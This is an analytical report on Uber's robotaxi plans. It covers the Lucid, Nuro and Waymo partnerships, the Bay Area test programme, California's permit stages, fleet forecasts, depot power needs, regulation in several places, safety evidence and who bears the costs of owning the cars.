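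Uber could afford to lose its $500 million investment in Lucid, which is about 5% of its free cash flow over the year to June 2026. Losing the cars would hurt Uber more, especially if Lucid failed in 2028, when there would be little time to order replacements. Uber would then need its other partners to supply more, and Rivian's 40,000 optional cars would not be available until 2030. Most likely, though, PIF will keep paying and the mid-size robotaxis will arrive late.

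### Did Uber's money bring in the rest?

Krishnamurthy said that Uber's partners raised $2.50 from other investors for every dollar from Uber, and that Uber helped them do so as an anchor investor, one whose early commitment reassures others. PIF's part in Lucid suggests that some of this money might have come without Uber.

In April 2026, Uber put $200 million into Lucid and PIF put in $550 million, or $2.75 for each of Uber's dollars. Krishnamurthy was speaking about self-driving software companies, so he may not have counted Lucid. But the case illustrates the problem with his figure, because PIF would probably have put in more money in 2026 even without Uber. PIF already controlled Lucid and had opened its loan facility almost a year before Uber's original deal. Uber's larger order may have persuaded PIF to invest more than it had planned, but nobody outside the negotiations can say how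 much more.

Uber also chooses which companies to back, and it presumably prefers those with good technology and strong prospects, which attract other investors too. It may sometimes join because others have already agreed to invest. The $2.50 figure would be the same in each case.

Uber probably helps its partners raise money. A self-driving start-up with access to Uber's passengers has a clearer way to earn money, and a carmaker with a minimum order is safer to lend to. One could estimate the effect by comparing Uber's partners with similar companies that raised money without Uber, or by finding investors who agreed to invest only if Uber did.

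## How does the San Francisco robotaxi work, and how far has it got?

The Lucid Gravity is the first of the cars Uber has promised to buy, and Uber plans to launch it in the San Francisco Bay Area. As of late November 2026, the public could not yet ride in one. On 24 November, Uber, Lucid and Nuro announced that they had begun testing the cars on public roads with no safety operator aboard. They plan to start paid rides in the first quarter of 2027 (Kothari, *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch*).

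The tests without an operator are taking place in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, 30 to 40 miles south of San Francisco. Nuro's permit for these tests does not cover the city.

Lucid builds the car, which has three rows of seats. Nuro supplies the Level 4 self-driving system, the Nuro Driver, and runs the tests. Uber designed what riders see and use in the cabin, according to *Lucid, Nuro, And Uber Unveil Global Robotaxi, Begin Autonomous Road Testing* (Chowdhry, 2026). It will bring in passengers through its app. Uber also plans to own and operate the service, probably with another company's help, according to *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi* (The Next Web, 2026). Nuro holds the main self-driving permits, so Uber depends on Nuro for both the driving and permission to run the cars.

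The ordinary Gravity can travel up to 450 miles on a charge and add 200 miles in as little as 11 minutes, which should leave a robotaxi more time to carry passengers. But Kothari notes that Lucid has not said how much the weight of the self-driving equipment reduces the range.

### From request to drop-off

Once the service opens, Uber would have to check that a robotaxi can make a rider's whole trip before sending one. Nuro's permit for testing without an operator covers Santa Clara and San Mateo counties at up to 45 mph, day or night, in conditions that include light rain and light to moderate fog, according to the list that the California DMV (2026) updated on 5 November. If the same limits applied to the public service, a car could take a rider from Palo Alto to Sunnyvale on ordinary streets but could not keep up with normal freeway traffic. Uber would have to send a human driver for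 a trip to San Francisco or in a heavy storm.

On the way, the car senses the road with cameras, radar and lidar. Cameras can pick out a red light or a cyclist's hand signal, but they judge distance less precisely and can struggle in glare. Radar measures distance and speed directly and works well in fog, but its picture is coarse. Lidar builds a detailed three-dimensional picture by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Light travels about a foot in a billionth of a second, so a pulse that returns after 400 billionths of a second has bounced off something about 200 feet away. At 45 mph, the car would cover that distance in about three seconds.

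Software running on an Nvidia computer in the car combines these readings to work out where everything is and how fast it is moving. It then predicts what each road user will do over the next few seconds. A cyclist coming up behind a parked van, for example, will probably swing out around it but might stop. The software can give each possibility a probability and compare several paths for the car. Even if the chance of the cyclist swinging out were only 5%, the car should hold back, because a collision is much worse than a short delay. The software repeats this process many times a second.

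Sometimes the software can't find an acceptable path, for example when a delivery truck blocks the lane and the car can't pass without crossing a solid line. Robotaxi companies usually handle such cases with remote assistance, in which a person in an operations centre looks at the car's camera images and advises it, perhaps by confirming that it can cross the line. The software still steers and brakes. Remote driving, in which the person controls the car directly, is riskier because the connection could lag or fail.

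California regulates both kinds of remote work. In April 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted training and licensing standards for remote drivers and assistants, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies that carry passengers in test cars without a safety operator must also keep a link open between the passengers and remote staff throughout the ride.

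A Level 4 car must be able to stop safely without anyone's help, since the connection might fail at the same time as something else. If a sensor breaks or thick fog sets in, the system should bring the car to what engineers call a minimal risk condition, usually by pulling over and switching on the hazard lights. If there is no space at the kerb, the car may have to stop in its lane, where it could block an ambulance. Under the April rules, companies must answer emergency crews' calls within 30 seconds and give them a way to override the system and move the car by hand. Local officials can close an area to robotaxis during an emergency, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave.

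Drop-off is among the hardest parts of a robotaxi trip, The Next Web reports. The car has to find a legal space close to where the rider wants to go, and the rider has to open a door without hitting a passing cyclist. A human driver can agree with a passenger to stop just past the bus stop, but a robotaxi needs another way to settle such details.

### Rules written by hand, or driving learned from data

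Early self-driving software relied heavily on rules that engineers wrote by hand. At a four-way stop, for example, the car might wait for every vehicle that had arrived before it. But people often wave each other through or edge forward out of turn, so engineers had to add exceptions, and then exceptions to those. Each new city brought unfamiliar junctions and driving habits. A change that fixed one situation could also cause trouble in another.

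Developers already used machine learning to recognise objects in camera images. In an end-to-end system, they use it for the whole task, so a single model takes in the sensor data and produces the path the car should follow. They typically start by training the model on recordings of human driving. Suppose the model's path misses the human driver's position by 1 foot after one second, 2 feet after two seconds and 4 feet after three. A common measure of the error adds the squares of the misses, which here gives 1 + 4 + 16 = 21. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce this error across an enormous number of recordings. Developers don't have to write a rule for four-way stops, because the recordings contain thousands of them.

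A model that learns by copying good drivers has few examples of how to recover from drifting towards the kerb, because good drivers rarely do it. If the model drifts slightly, it may make a bigger mistake because its training barely covered that situation. Developers try to correct this in simulation, where the software can learn from its mistakes without hurting anyone. A fully learned system is also harder to inspect, because when it brakes for no obvious reason, engineers can't look up the rule responsible. Many developers therefore use a learned model to propose a path and simpler hand-written checks to reject any path that would run a red light or hit something.

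Nuro calls its technology "AI-first", which suggests that learned models handle much of the driving. But the phrase would fit either a purely end-to-end system or one that combines learned models with hand-written checks. How much the system learns from data matters for the rest of Uber's plan, because software that learns from data should need less new engineering in each city. Such software also needs driving data to learn from, so the kind that Uber's AV Labs team collects could be valuable to the company's partners.

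### From the first test cars to empty driver's seats

Lucid delivered the first test cars in September 2025, two months after the original deal. In late October, the companies chose the Bay Area as their first market. People were still driving the cars then, according to Transport Topics' *Uber Rolls Out in San Francisco With Lucid, Nuro Robotaxis* (2025). In December, Nuro began testing them in self-driving mode with safety operators behind the wheel. In January 2026, the three companies showed a nearly final design at CES, a technology trade show in Las Vegas.

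Electrek (2026) reported on 13 April that selected Uber employees could order the robotaxis through the app. The cars drove themselves, with a safety operator aboard. These rides tested the software, the car and the service together, including pickups and drop-offs.

In November, the companies began running cars without operators. Uber's employees will be among the first to ride in them "in the coming months", according to *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026), so these cars are apparently not carrying passengers yet.

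*Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the companies had planned to open the service to the public in 2026, and as of June still expected to do so. A delay of about three months isn't long for a self-driving project, but it leaves only about four months between the first announced tests without an operator and the latest launch date that would meet the new target.

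The test fleet has grown more slowly than the number of cars on order. In May, Nuro (2026) said it was operating nearly 100 Gravitys. Electrek's *Nuro secures California driverless permit for Lucid Gravity Uber robotaxis* (2026) put deliveries at 75 in the same month, possibly from an older count. By November the fleet had more than 100 cars, with better hardware and software than the earlier test cars, though only some may run without an operator at any one time. Uber has said the public will ride in a separate fleet, so Lucid must also build and equip those cars before the service can grow.

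### How much has the testing proved?

Before removing the operators, Nuro tested the car without a driver on a closed course in Las Vegas and ran large-scale simulations, Faisal reports. On a closed course, engineers can repeat dangerous events, such as a pedestrian stepping out or another car failing to give way, without endangering the public. In simulation, they can vary the speeds and angles thousands of times, but the results are only as realistic as the simulated people and cars. Road tests can reveal problems nobody thought to simulate. Nuro has run them around the clock in the Bay Area and Houston.

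The companies' announcements contain little evidence of how well the car drove. Nuro's progress update in May gave the size of its fleet but no totals for miles, crashes or disengagements (when the self-driving system gives up control or the safety operator takes over). Companies logged more than 9 million test miles in California in the year to 30 November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California*, but that total excludes Nuro's self-driving tests of the Gravity, which began only in December.

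A low number of disengagements would be weak evidence of safety, because a company can reduce it by choosing easier roads or telling its operators to intervene less often. California is moving to more specific measures, including system failures, sudden braking, traffic violations and stuck cars. Reports of stuck cars could be especially useful for judging a service like Uber's, since a car can hold up traffic without crashing.

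The April rules also require a company to complete at least 50,000 test miles with a safety operator and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. If all 100 cars took part, Nuro could meet the second requirement with only 500 miles per car.

Driving 50,000 miles also cannot show that a car is safer than a human driver. Police in the United States record roughly one crash for every 500,000 miles that people drive. A robotaxi with the same crash rate would have about a 90% chance of driving 50,000 miles without a recorded crash. If it crashed five times as often, it would still have about a 61% chance. The mileage rule can reveal frequent faults, but it could easily fail to detect a system several times as dangerous as an average driver.

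The DMV therefore also requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car, its software and the company's operations are safe. The DMV may consult outside experts when reviewing it, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Nuro's safety case will probably be better evidence of whether the car is ready than its test mileage.

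### California's two sets of permits

In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on San Francisco's streets without the necessary permits, and the DMV ordered it to remove them about a week later, Maxwell recalls. This time Nuro has been collecting permits step by step.

A robotaxi company needs approval from two state agencies. The DMV decides whether its cars may drive themselves on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry passengers and charge them. The DMV's April rules left the CPUC's requirements unchanged, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

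The DMV issues permits in three stages: testing with a safety operator, testing without one, and deployment, which allows commercial use. The CPUC has a pilot programme for free rides and a deployment programme for paid ones, and each has a version with a safety operator and a version without. A company needs the matching DMV testing permit for a pilot, and a DMV deployment permit before it can charge fares, according to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*.

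The table shows where Nuro stood on these permits in 2026. Uber was not on any of the DMV's lists in November.

| Permit | What it allows | Nuro's position |
|---|---|---|
| DMV testing with a safety operator | Testing on any public road in California | Has it |
| DMV testing without an operator | Testing within approved areas and conditions | Has it for the Gravity in Santa Clara and San Mateo counties, up to 45 mph |
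| DMV deployment | Commercial use | Has one at 25–35 mph in the same counties, probably only for deliveries |
| CPUC pilot with a safety operator | Free passenger rides | Has it until May 2029 |
| CPUC pilot without an operator | Free passenger rides | Did not have it in May |
| CPUC deployment without an operator | Paid passenger rides | Did not have it in summer |

Nuro is further from a paid service than its DMV deployment permit suggests. Smart Cities Dive (2020) reported that the DMV issued Nuro the state's first deployment permit in December 2020, for a delivery business in the same two counties. Nuro already had a deployment permit in October 2025, when people were still driving the Gravitys manually, so the DMV is very unlikely to have approved that car under it. In May 2026, Electrek reported that Nuro still needed a deployment permit for Uber's service and had not applied for one.

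Nuro says the DMV gave it permission in April to test the Gravity without an operator, though several news reports dated the permission to May. Only six companies had such a permit in November. The CPUC issued its pilot permit in early May. In its *Request for Exemption From the Commercial Registration Requirement for Drivered Pilot Program* (2026), Nuro told the CPUC that it would use both Gravitys and Toyota Priuses and put a trained safety operator on every passenger trip.

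Uber's employees had started riding in the cars almost a month before the CPUC issued that permit. The companies presumably regarded those rides as vehicle testing rather than a passenger service. It is less clear whether they could treat rides without an operator the same way. Nuro said in May that its CPUC permit did not cover such rides, so it may need the second pilot permit before employees can take them.

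### Could paid rides start by the end of March?

A paid launch by the end of March looks ambitious. Nuro would need a DMV deployment permit that covers the Gravity robotaxi, and then the CPUC's permission to charge for rides without an operator. It could probably finish the required test miles within weeks, but it has less control over how long the two agencies take to review its applications.

Companies apply to the CPUC for permission through a filing called an advice letter, which others can protest. CPUC staff commonly suspend these filings for further review, according to the commission's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status* (2026). Cruise, a robotaxi company then owned by General Motors, filed the first request on 5 November 2021, and the CPUC approved it almost seven months later, on 2 June 2022. If Nuro had applied on the day it announced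 its tests without operators and waited as long, it would get a decision in June 2027. The decision could come sooner because the CPUC now has more experience, and Nuro may have applied before November. Even so, the companies have left little time for a protest or a request for more evidence.

Uber and Nuro could open the service to the public sooner by not charging. Amazon's Zoox did this in San Francisco, where its rides were still free in the summer of 2026 because it lacked permission to charge, according to The Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* (2026). Nuro would still need the CPUC's pilot permit for rides without an operator, but it would not have to wait for either deployment permit. Uber would bear the full cost of each trip, which it could afford with a small fleet in a few suburbs.

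## How many robotaxis run on Uber, and what limits the number?

On 4 November, Khosrowshahi forecast that Uber would have about 700 driverless cars on its app by the end of 2026, before the Bay Area service opens, and "over 2,000 in 2027". FinancialContent's *Uber (NYSE:UBER) posts Q3 2026 sales in line with estimates* (2026) quotes the 2027 forecast in English, and that wording gives Uber until the end of that year. ABC Bourse translated it into French as more than 2,000 cars "by 2027", which would have meant almost tripling the fleet within weeks. Khosrowshahi counted only "fully driverless" cars, which excludes robotaxis that still carry a safety operator.

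S&P Global (2026) wrote that Uber intended to have 100,000 self-driving vehicles by 2027, about 50 times Uber's own forecast. The figure probably comes from Uber's 2025 agreement with Nvidia, which set a goal of 100,000 vehicles over time, starting in 2027.

### Seven cities by August

In August 2026 Uber had robotaxis in seven cities. On Uber's call that month, Khosrowshahi said he was tracking launches "both with vehicle operators and then without", so a city counts as launched even if every car has a paid employee in the front seat.

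Uber did not name the seven cities in its August remarks or say how many cars each one had. The table lists six services that opened by the end of 2025 and probably cover most of those cities. It describes them mainly as they were at launch, and several have changed since. A dash means that Uber and its partner announced no clear figure.

| City | Partner | First public rides on Uber | Early service area | Early number of cars | Safety operator at launch |
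|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi | WeRide | December 2024 | Yas and Saadiyat islands, and airport routes | – | Yes; rides without one began in November 2025 |
| Austin | Waymo | March 2025 | 37 square miles, later about 90 | About 100 in May 2025 | No |
| Atlanta | Waymo | June 2025 | 65 square miles | Dozens | No |
| Riyadh | WeRide | October 2025 | Selected sites | – | Yes |
| Dallas | Avride | December 2025 | 9 square miles around downtown | – | Yes |
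| Dubai | WeRide | December 2025 | Two coastal districts | – | Yes |

Only the two Waymo cities started without operators. Waymo had already spent years running driverless cars elsewhere, while WeRide took almost a year after its first Uber rides in Abu Dhabi to begin offering rides without an operator. If other partners take as long, many of the cities Uber opened in late 2026 will not have driverless cars until late 2027.

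### Ten cities, then fifteen

In November 2025, the financial news service TheFly reported that Uber expected to have self-driving cars in at least 10 cities by the end of 2026. It had launched in four at the time. By April 2026, the target was at least 15 cities, about half of them in the United States, according to S&P Global. In August, Uber said "as many as 15", making 15 the maximum instead of the minimum.

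Uber had seven cities in August, having added three in nine months, and would need eight more in the remaining five months to reach 15. Khosrowshahi named five places with launches due by the end of the year: the Bay Area, Las Vegas, London, Tokyo and Zagreb. The public launch in the Bay Area has since slipped to 2027. If the other four open on time and none was already among the seven, Uber would have 11 cities, more than its original target but four short of 15. Other candidates include Hong Kong, Houston, Madrid and Zurich, which S&P Global also listed among Uber's plans for 2026.

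The number of cities is a poor measure of the size of the service, though. Ten cars in each of 15 cities, or 150 in total, would meet the higher target.

### What share of Uber's trips?

Khosrowshahi told analysts in August that AVs were making hundreds of thousands of trips a week, less than 0.5% of the roughly 300 million on Uber. The 300 million figure is about right, since the third-quarter total that secwatch.observer reported works out to about 312 million a week.

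The 0.5% is a very loose upper limit. Khosrowshahi said a robotaxi's daily trips on Uber often number in the mid-20s to low 30s. At 30 trips a day, 700 cars would make 147,000 trips a week, or 0.05% of Uber's total. Cars with safety operators would add some trips, but Uber would need roughly 7,100 robotaxis working at that rate to reach 0.5%. His "hundreds of thousands" may therefore have included trips that Waymo and others sell through their own apps.

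The comparison also understates the importance of robotaxis where they operate, because the 300 million trips include meal deliveries and rides in thousands of towns without them. Uber doesn't separate rides from deliveries in that total, but the split can be estimated roughly from its accounts. Customers spent nearly as much on deliveries as on rides in the third quarter, and Uber says an average delivery costs several times as much as an average ride. If a delivery costs twice as much, about two-thirds of the trips are rides, or 200 million a week. The 700 cars would then account for 0.07% of rides.

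Robotaxis can provide a much larger share of Uber's trips in a single city than they do worldwide. YipitData, a market research firm, estimated that Waymo's cars provided about a fifth of Uber's rides in Austin within weeks of their launch in March 2025. That may be too high. A hundred cars making 25 trips a day each would provide 17,500 rides a week, and if that were a fifth of the total, Uber would have had fewer than 90,000 rides a week in a metropolitan area of about 2.5 million people. But even if the true share was only 5%, it was 100 times the share of Uber's worldwide trips that 700 cars would provide. Robotaxis could therefore affect drivers in Austin long before they had a noticeable effect on Uber's accounts.

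### From 2,000 cars to 120,000

Uber's partners have committed 120,000 vehicles, 60 times the 2,000 that Uber expects in 2027. To reach 120,000 by 2031, the fleet would have to grow about 2.8-fold every year. The table shows that growth and the share of Uber's current 300 million weekly trips that the cars could carry if each made 30 trips a day.

| End of year | Robotaxis on Uber | Share of 300 million weekly trips |
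|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2,000 | 0.14% |
| 2028 | 5,600 | 0.4% |
| 2029 | 15,500 | 1.1% |
| 2030 | 43,000 | 3.0% |
| 2031 | 120,000 | 8.4% |

Growth of 2.8-fold is no faster than Uber's forecast for 2027, when it expects the fleet to grow from 700 to 2,000 cars. But that growth takes only 1,300 more cars, while the last step in the table takes 77,000. A company can add 1,300 cars with a few depots and some engineers. Adding 77,000 would need several car factories and hundreds of depots, each with space for a few hundred cars.

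The contracts suggest slower growth. Uber has six years from the start of production to take its Lucids, so the last of the mid-size cars could arrive as late as 2034. If the fleet took until then to reach 120,000, it would grow about 1.8-fold a year. It might never reach 120,000, because robotaxis wear out quickly and the first would probably be scrapped before the last were delivered.

### Cars and software

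Uber has ordered many cars, but too few are ready for the road. Most of the large orders don't start until 2028. Until then, Uber depends on the Gravity and whatever its other partners can supply.

Waymo could supply cars soonest, but it needs Uber less and less. Szumski (2026) points out in *Uber Earnings*, a note for the investment research firm Morningstar, that Waymo has increasingly entered new American cities alone, which makes it more likely that Uber will have to finance cars itself. Khosrowshahi said in August that he expected the partnership in Austin and Atlanta to continue into 2027. He also said Uber did not want to depend on one partner. If Waymo left, Uber would lose the only two services in the first table that had no operators from the start.

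Szumski reports that drivers are scarce in some countries outside the United States, partly because of high fuel prices, and warns that the shortage may force Uber to adopt robotaxis faster than it would like and earn less from each one. But Uber can't easily move robotaxis to cities that are short of drivers, because the software has to be ready for each city first.

Preparing the software for a new city takes a long time even when the car is finished. Engineers usually begin by mapping the streets and recording how people drive there. They then find and fix situations that the software handles badly, such as an unusual tram crossing or a junction where drivers ignore the lane markings. Next, they test the cars with operators, then without them. In London and Tokyo, the software also has to handle driving on the left. Each time the engineers change the software to suit one city, they have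 to check that it still works in the others.

If paid rides in the Bay Area begin on schedule, they will start about 18 months after the first test cars were delivered. Nvidia's plan with Uber covers 28 cities by 2028. At 18 months per city, one team launching in one city at a time would need 42 years, so the plan is feasible only if many teams work at once or later cities go much faster.

Uber said in August that every launch makes the next one quicker and more efficient. That is plausible for its own part of the work, such as finding depots and connecting partners to the app, and machine-learned driving software should help too. But the record is too short to confirm it. Three new cities opened in nine months, and the crowded schedule for the end of the year has already slipped in one place.

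Khosrowshahi likens self-driving to the market for large AI models, in which several companies' systems compete and customers choose the right one for each task. Working with many partners slows Uber down, however, because each company has to convince regulators separately. Wayve's safe miles in London, for example, don't show that Nuro's software is safe in Palo Alto. But having many partners also makes Uber less exposed to any single fault, because if a regulator grounded one partner's entire fleet, the others could keep driving.

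### Depots and electricity

Every robotaxi needs somewhere to charge, and people to clean it and check its sensors. Gig drivers look after their own cars at home, unpaid and without Uber's oversight. A robotaxi company has to rent a site close to its passengers, because its cars earn no fares while driving to a distant depot.

Getting enough electricity can delay a depot longer than getting a lease. A car that drives 150 miles a day and travels 3 miles per kilowatt-hour needs 50 kilowatt-hours a day, so a depot for 100 such cars needs 5,000. Charging them evenly over eight hours at night would take 625 kilowatts, about the average demand of 500 American homes. A utility may first have to install a new transformer or strengthen the local lines, which can take a year or more. Charging some cars during the day would spread the load but take them off the road when people want rides.

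By the same calculation, all 120,000 cars would need 750 megawatts, similar to the output of a large power station. Spread over dozens of cities, that shouldn't strain the grid as a whole. It is harder to find many sites with enough space and power in the expensive parts of cities where people take the most rides. Until about 2028, though, software and permits will probably limit Uber more than depots will, because a few hundred cars in a city need only a handful of sites.

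### Federal rules on the car

In the United States, the federal government regulates how manufacturers build cars, and the states decide who or what may drive them. Carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and companies don't need federal approval for self-driving software before putting it on the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterwards and press for a recall, and since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

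The standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags, and were written for cars with human drivers. The Gravity has little trouble meeting them because it keeps its steering wheel and pedals. Zoox's robotaxi has neither, so Zoox needs an exemption. The law has long limited the usual kind of exemption to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer, though Congress has debated raising the number. Khosrowshahi said in August that Zoox had just received approval to "scale its robotaxi", presumably through such an exemption. Under the old limit, Zoox could build at most 2,500 cars a year, about 2% of Uber's 120,000, and it would want many of them for its own app.

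Another federal rule limits which partners Uber can use in the United States. In January 2025 the Commerce Department barred the sale of connected cars with Chinese self-driving software, starting with the 2027 model year. Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide are among the world's most experienced developers of self-driving systems, but for now Uber can use their systems only abroad, mainly in the Gulf and Europe.

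### Texas and Washington, DC

Texas has been one of the easiest places to launch robotaxis. A 2017 state law let companies run driverless cars and stopped cities from making their own rules. In 2025 the legislature added a requirement for state authorisation, which took effect in 2026. A company must declare, among other things, that its cars can obey traffic law and stop safely if the system fails. It must also give emergency services a plan for dealing with the cars. The state can suspend a company whose cars endanger the public. Texas does not set a minimum number of test miles, as California now does.

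A 2012 law in Washington, DC, allows self-driving cars only with a driver in the seat who is ready to take over at any moment, so companies can test robotaxis there but not operate them without a driver. The city was still debating new rules in August 2026, when Khosrowshahi said that robotaxis must not block the streets when a presidential motorcade comes through. Nearly all cities have similar disruptions, such as parades, fires and burst water mains.

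Khosrowshahi argued that it can be worth slowing down to get rules that last, because moving too fast could provoke public anger like that over AI data centres. He may well be right, but the argument also suits Uber, since Waymo has far more driverless cars ready for any city that opens quickly. Some lawmakers want to protect drivers' jobs as well as public safety, which could close a city to robotaxis even if they drive well.

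### London's licences for Wayve

Britain requires separate permission for the car and the passenger service. Uber announced on 5 August that Wayve's cars had received private hire vehicle licences in London and that it expected to launch within weeks. Ordinary Uber cars in the city need the same licence. Transport for London issues it after checking that a vehicle is fit to carry paying passengers, but the licence is not a judgement on how well the car drives itself.

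A private hire vehicle in London also needs a licensed driver, so Wayve's first passengers will probably travel with a safety operator who holds a private hire licence. Uber will still have to pay that operator's wages.

Wayve would need a different permission, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, to remove the operator. The government plans to bring the full Act into force in 2027, but it brought forward a permit scheme for pilot passenger services to 2026. A company with such a permit doesn't have to follow the usual private hire rules, though Transport for London must consent to a taxi-like service. The Act also requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

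### School buses, sirens and dark traffic lights

Some of the incidents that worry regulators most have injured nobody. American drivers must stop when a school bus extends its stop sign, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Austin's school district counted at least 19 cases in which Waymo cars illegally passed its stopped buses. NHTSA had already opened an investigation in October, after a video showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus in Atlanta. Riders book Waymo's cars through Uber in both cities.

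Waymo updated its software, but the district reported more violations, and in December the company issued a recall covering about 3,000 cars. A robotaxi recall can simply be another software update. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused, and under state law the city could not force it to comply.

If a human driver illegally passes a school bus, the police can fine that person, and other drivers are unaffected. But a fault in Waymo's software is present in every car that runs it, though the company can also correct it everywhere at once if the correction works.

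Emergency scenes need more judgement, because a car has to recognise a fire hose across the road or an officer waving traffic back the way it came. San Francisco's fire department recorded more than 50 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work in roughly the first seven months of 2023, before most of the current fleets existed. California's April 2026 rules on emergency calls and closed areas are largely a response to such cases.

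As a robotaxi fleet grows, so does the risk that too many cars will need remote help at once. This happened to Waymo during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Its cars are supposed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. When the lights failed across much of the city, there were so many requests at once that some cars waited in the road and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service.

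The number of remote staff a company needs depends on how often its cars request help. If 1,000 cars each request help once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds to handle, about eight people can do the work. If each car requests help every five minutes, the company needs 100. It could keep far more staff than it usually needs, or have the cars request help less often, which is safe only if they can reliably handle those situations on their own. Uber's plan involves many partners, each with its own remote staff, so one power cut could cause a surge of requests for all of them at once.

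### How safe are the cars?

The best evidence on crashes is much more encouraging than the list of incidents, but nearly all of it concerns Waymo. In a peer-reviewed study published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo examined 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven with no one behind the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. They compared the cars' crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

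Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or a death. Serious crashes are rare, so the estimate is uncertain, and the data fit a reduction of 39% to 99%. The cars also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo's later updates cover more than 100 million miles and show similar reductions.

Waymo's own employees did the study, but companies must report these crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check much of the data. Crash rates for human drivers are harder to measure, because people often don't report minor crashes and the researchers had to estimate how many were missing. They also had to adjust for where Waymo drives, because a mile in central San Francisco is more dangerous than a mile in a quiet suburb. These problems matter less for serious crashes, which the police usually record. A separate study with the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims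 instead of police reports and found 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles.

Neither study provides much evidence about deaths. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so fewer than one death would be expected in 56.7 million miles of human driving. Crash rates also exclude most of the problems in Austin and San Francisco, such as a car passing a school bus without hitting a child, or blocking a fire engine. A regulator can reasonably believe that Waymo's cars prevent injuries and still object when they fail to stop for school buses.

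The main limit of this evidence for Uber is that it is about another company's software. A partner with 100 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would need more than ten years to cover 56.7 million miles. With 2,000 cars it would need about six months, but regulators may not want to allow that many before seeing evidence from those miles.

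## Who will own, finance and run the cars?

The robotaxis will lose value every year, whether or not anyone rides in them, and whoever buys them will bear that loss. The buyer could be Uber, a fleet company, an outside investor, or the company that developed the self-driving system.

Uber's deals allow the cars to be owned by Uber, by fleet operators or by the companies that develop robotaxis. Uber plans to own the Bay Area service, but its contracts with Lucid let fleet operators buy cars instead. Waymo owns the cars that Uber's customers ride in Austin and Atlanta. By mid-November 2026, Amazon's Zoox had put its driverless cars on Uber for the first time, as Singh (2026) reported in *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber*.

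### Who bears which cost?

The table shows who would normally bear each cost, though a contract can shift most of them.

| Cost | Uber owns the car | A fleet company or investor owns it | The self-driving company owns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | Uber | The owner and its lenders | The self-driving company |
| Loss of resale value | Uber | The owner, unless Uber guarantees a price | The self-driving company |
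| Idle time | Uber | The owner if it earns by the trip; Uber if it pays a fixed rent | The self-driving company if it earns by the trip; Uber if it pays a fixed rate |
| Repairs outside the warranty | Uber | Usually the owner | The self-driving company, unless Uber agrees to do them |
| Crashes | Uber and its insurers, with claims against the software company or carmaker if their product was at fault | The owner, Uber and their insurers, with the same claims | Mainly the self-driving company and its insurers, though victims may sue Uber too |

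Loss of resale value is especially hard to predict. If Uber buys a car for $75,000 and sells it five years later for $10,000, it loses $13,000 a year. If a better model makes the car obsolete after three years and Uber sells it for $5,000, the loss is more than $23,000 a year.

Hertz, the car rental company, made a mistake of this kind when it bought tens of thousands of electric cars, mostly Teslas, before the price of used ones fell. In January 2024 it said it would sell about 20,000 of them and record a charge of $245 million, or roughly $12,000 per car. Used robotaxis could be even harder to sell. A private buyer could drive a used Lucid, but Zoox's car has no steering wheel or pedals, so it would be worth very little outside a robotaxi fleet.

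Uber has lost money on cars before. In 2015 it set up Xchange Leasing to lease cars to drivers, many of them with poor credit. Two years later the Wall Street Journal reported that Uber was losing about $9,000 per car, when managers had expected to lose about $500. Uber soon left the business. Robotaxis should be easier to look after, because the company running them decides how they drive and when they are repaired, but Uber would still have to guess their resale value.

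Idle time costs Uber almost nothing today because drivers aren't paid while they wait for passengers. A robotaxi's owner has to pay for financing, insurance and depot space even when the car is idle. Uber told investors in November 2025 that it wanted to combine human drivers and self-driving cars in a single marketplace. This would help whoever owns the robotaxis, because human drivers could cover the Friday-night rush and the fleet could be small enough to stay busy on a Tuesday morning. Gig drivers would still absorb much of the idle time.

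Crashes are the most complicated item. When a human driver causes a crash during a trip, the insurance that Uber arranges usually pays. If a robotaxi causes one, the injured person might sue its owner, the software company, the carmaker and Uber, whose contracts would determine who reimburses whom. A 2018 British law makes this simpler for victims: the self-driving car's insurer pays the injured person first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

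### How far is this from the asset-light model?

Uber can take on an owner's risks by contract, so counting only the cars it owns would understate the change. In August 2025 Khosrowshahi described what Uber calls a merchant model, in which it pays a robotaxi company a fixed rate for its cars' services. If Uber paid $150 a day for each of 1,000 cars, it would owe about $55 million a year regardless of ridership. If the two companies shared the fares instead, they would also share the risk of low ridership. Waymo, Zoox or another developer could own the cars in either case.

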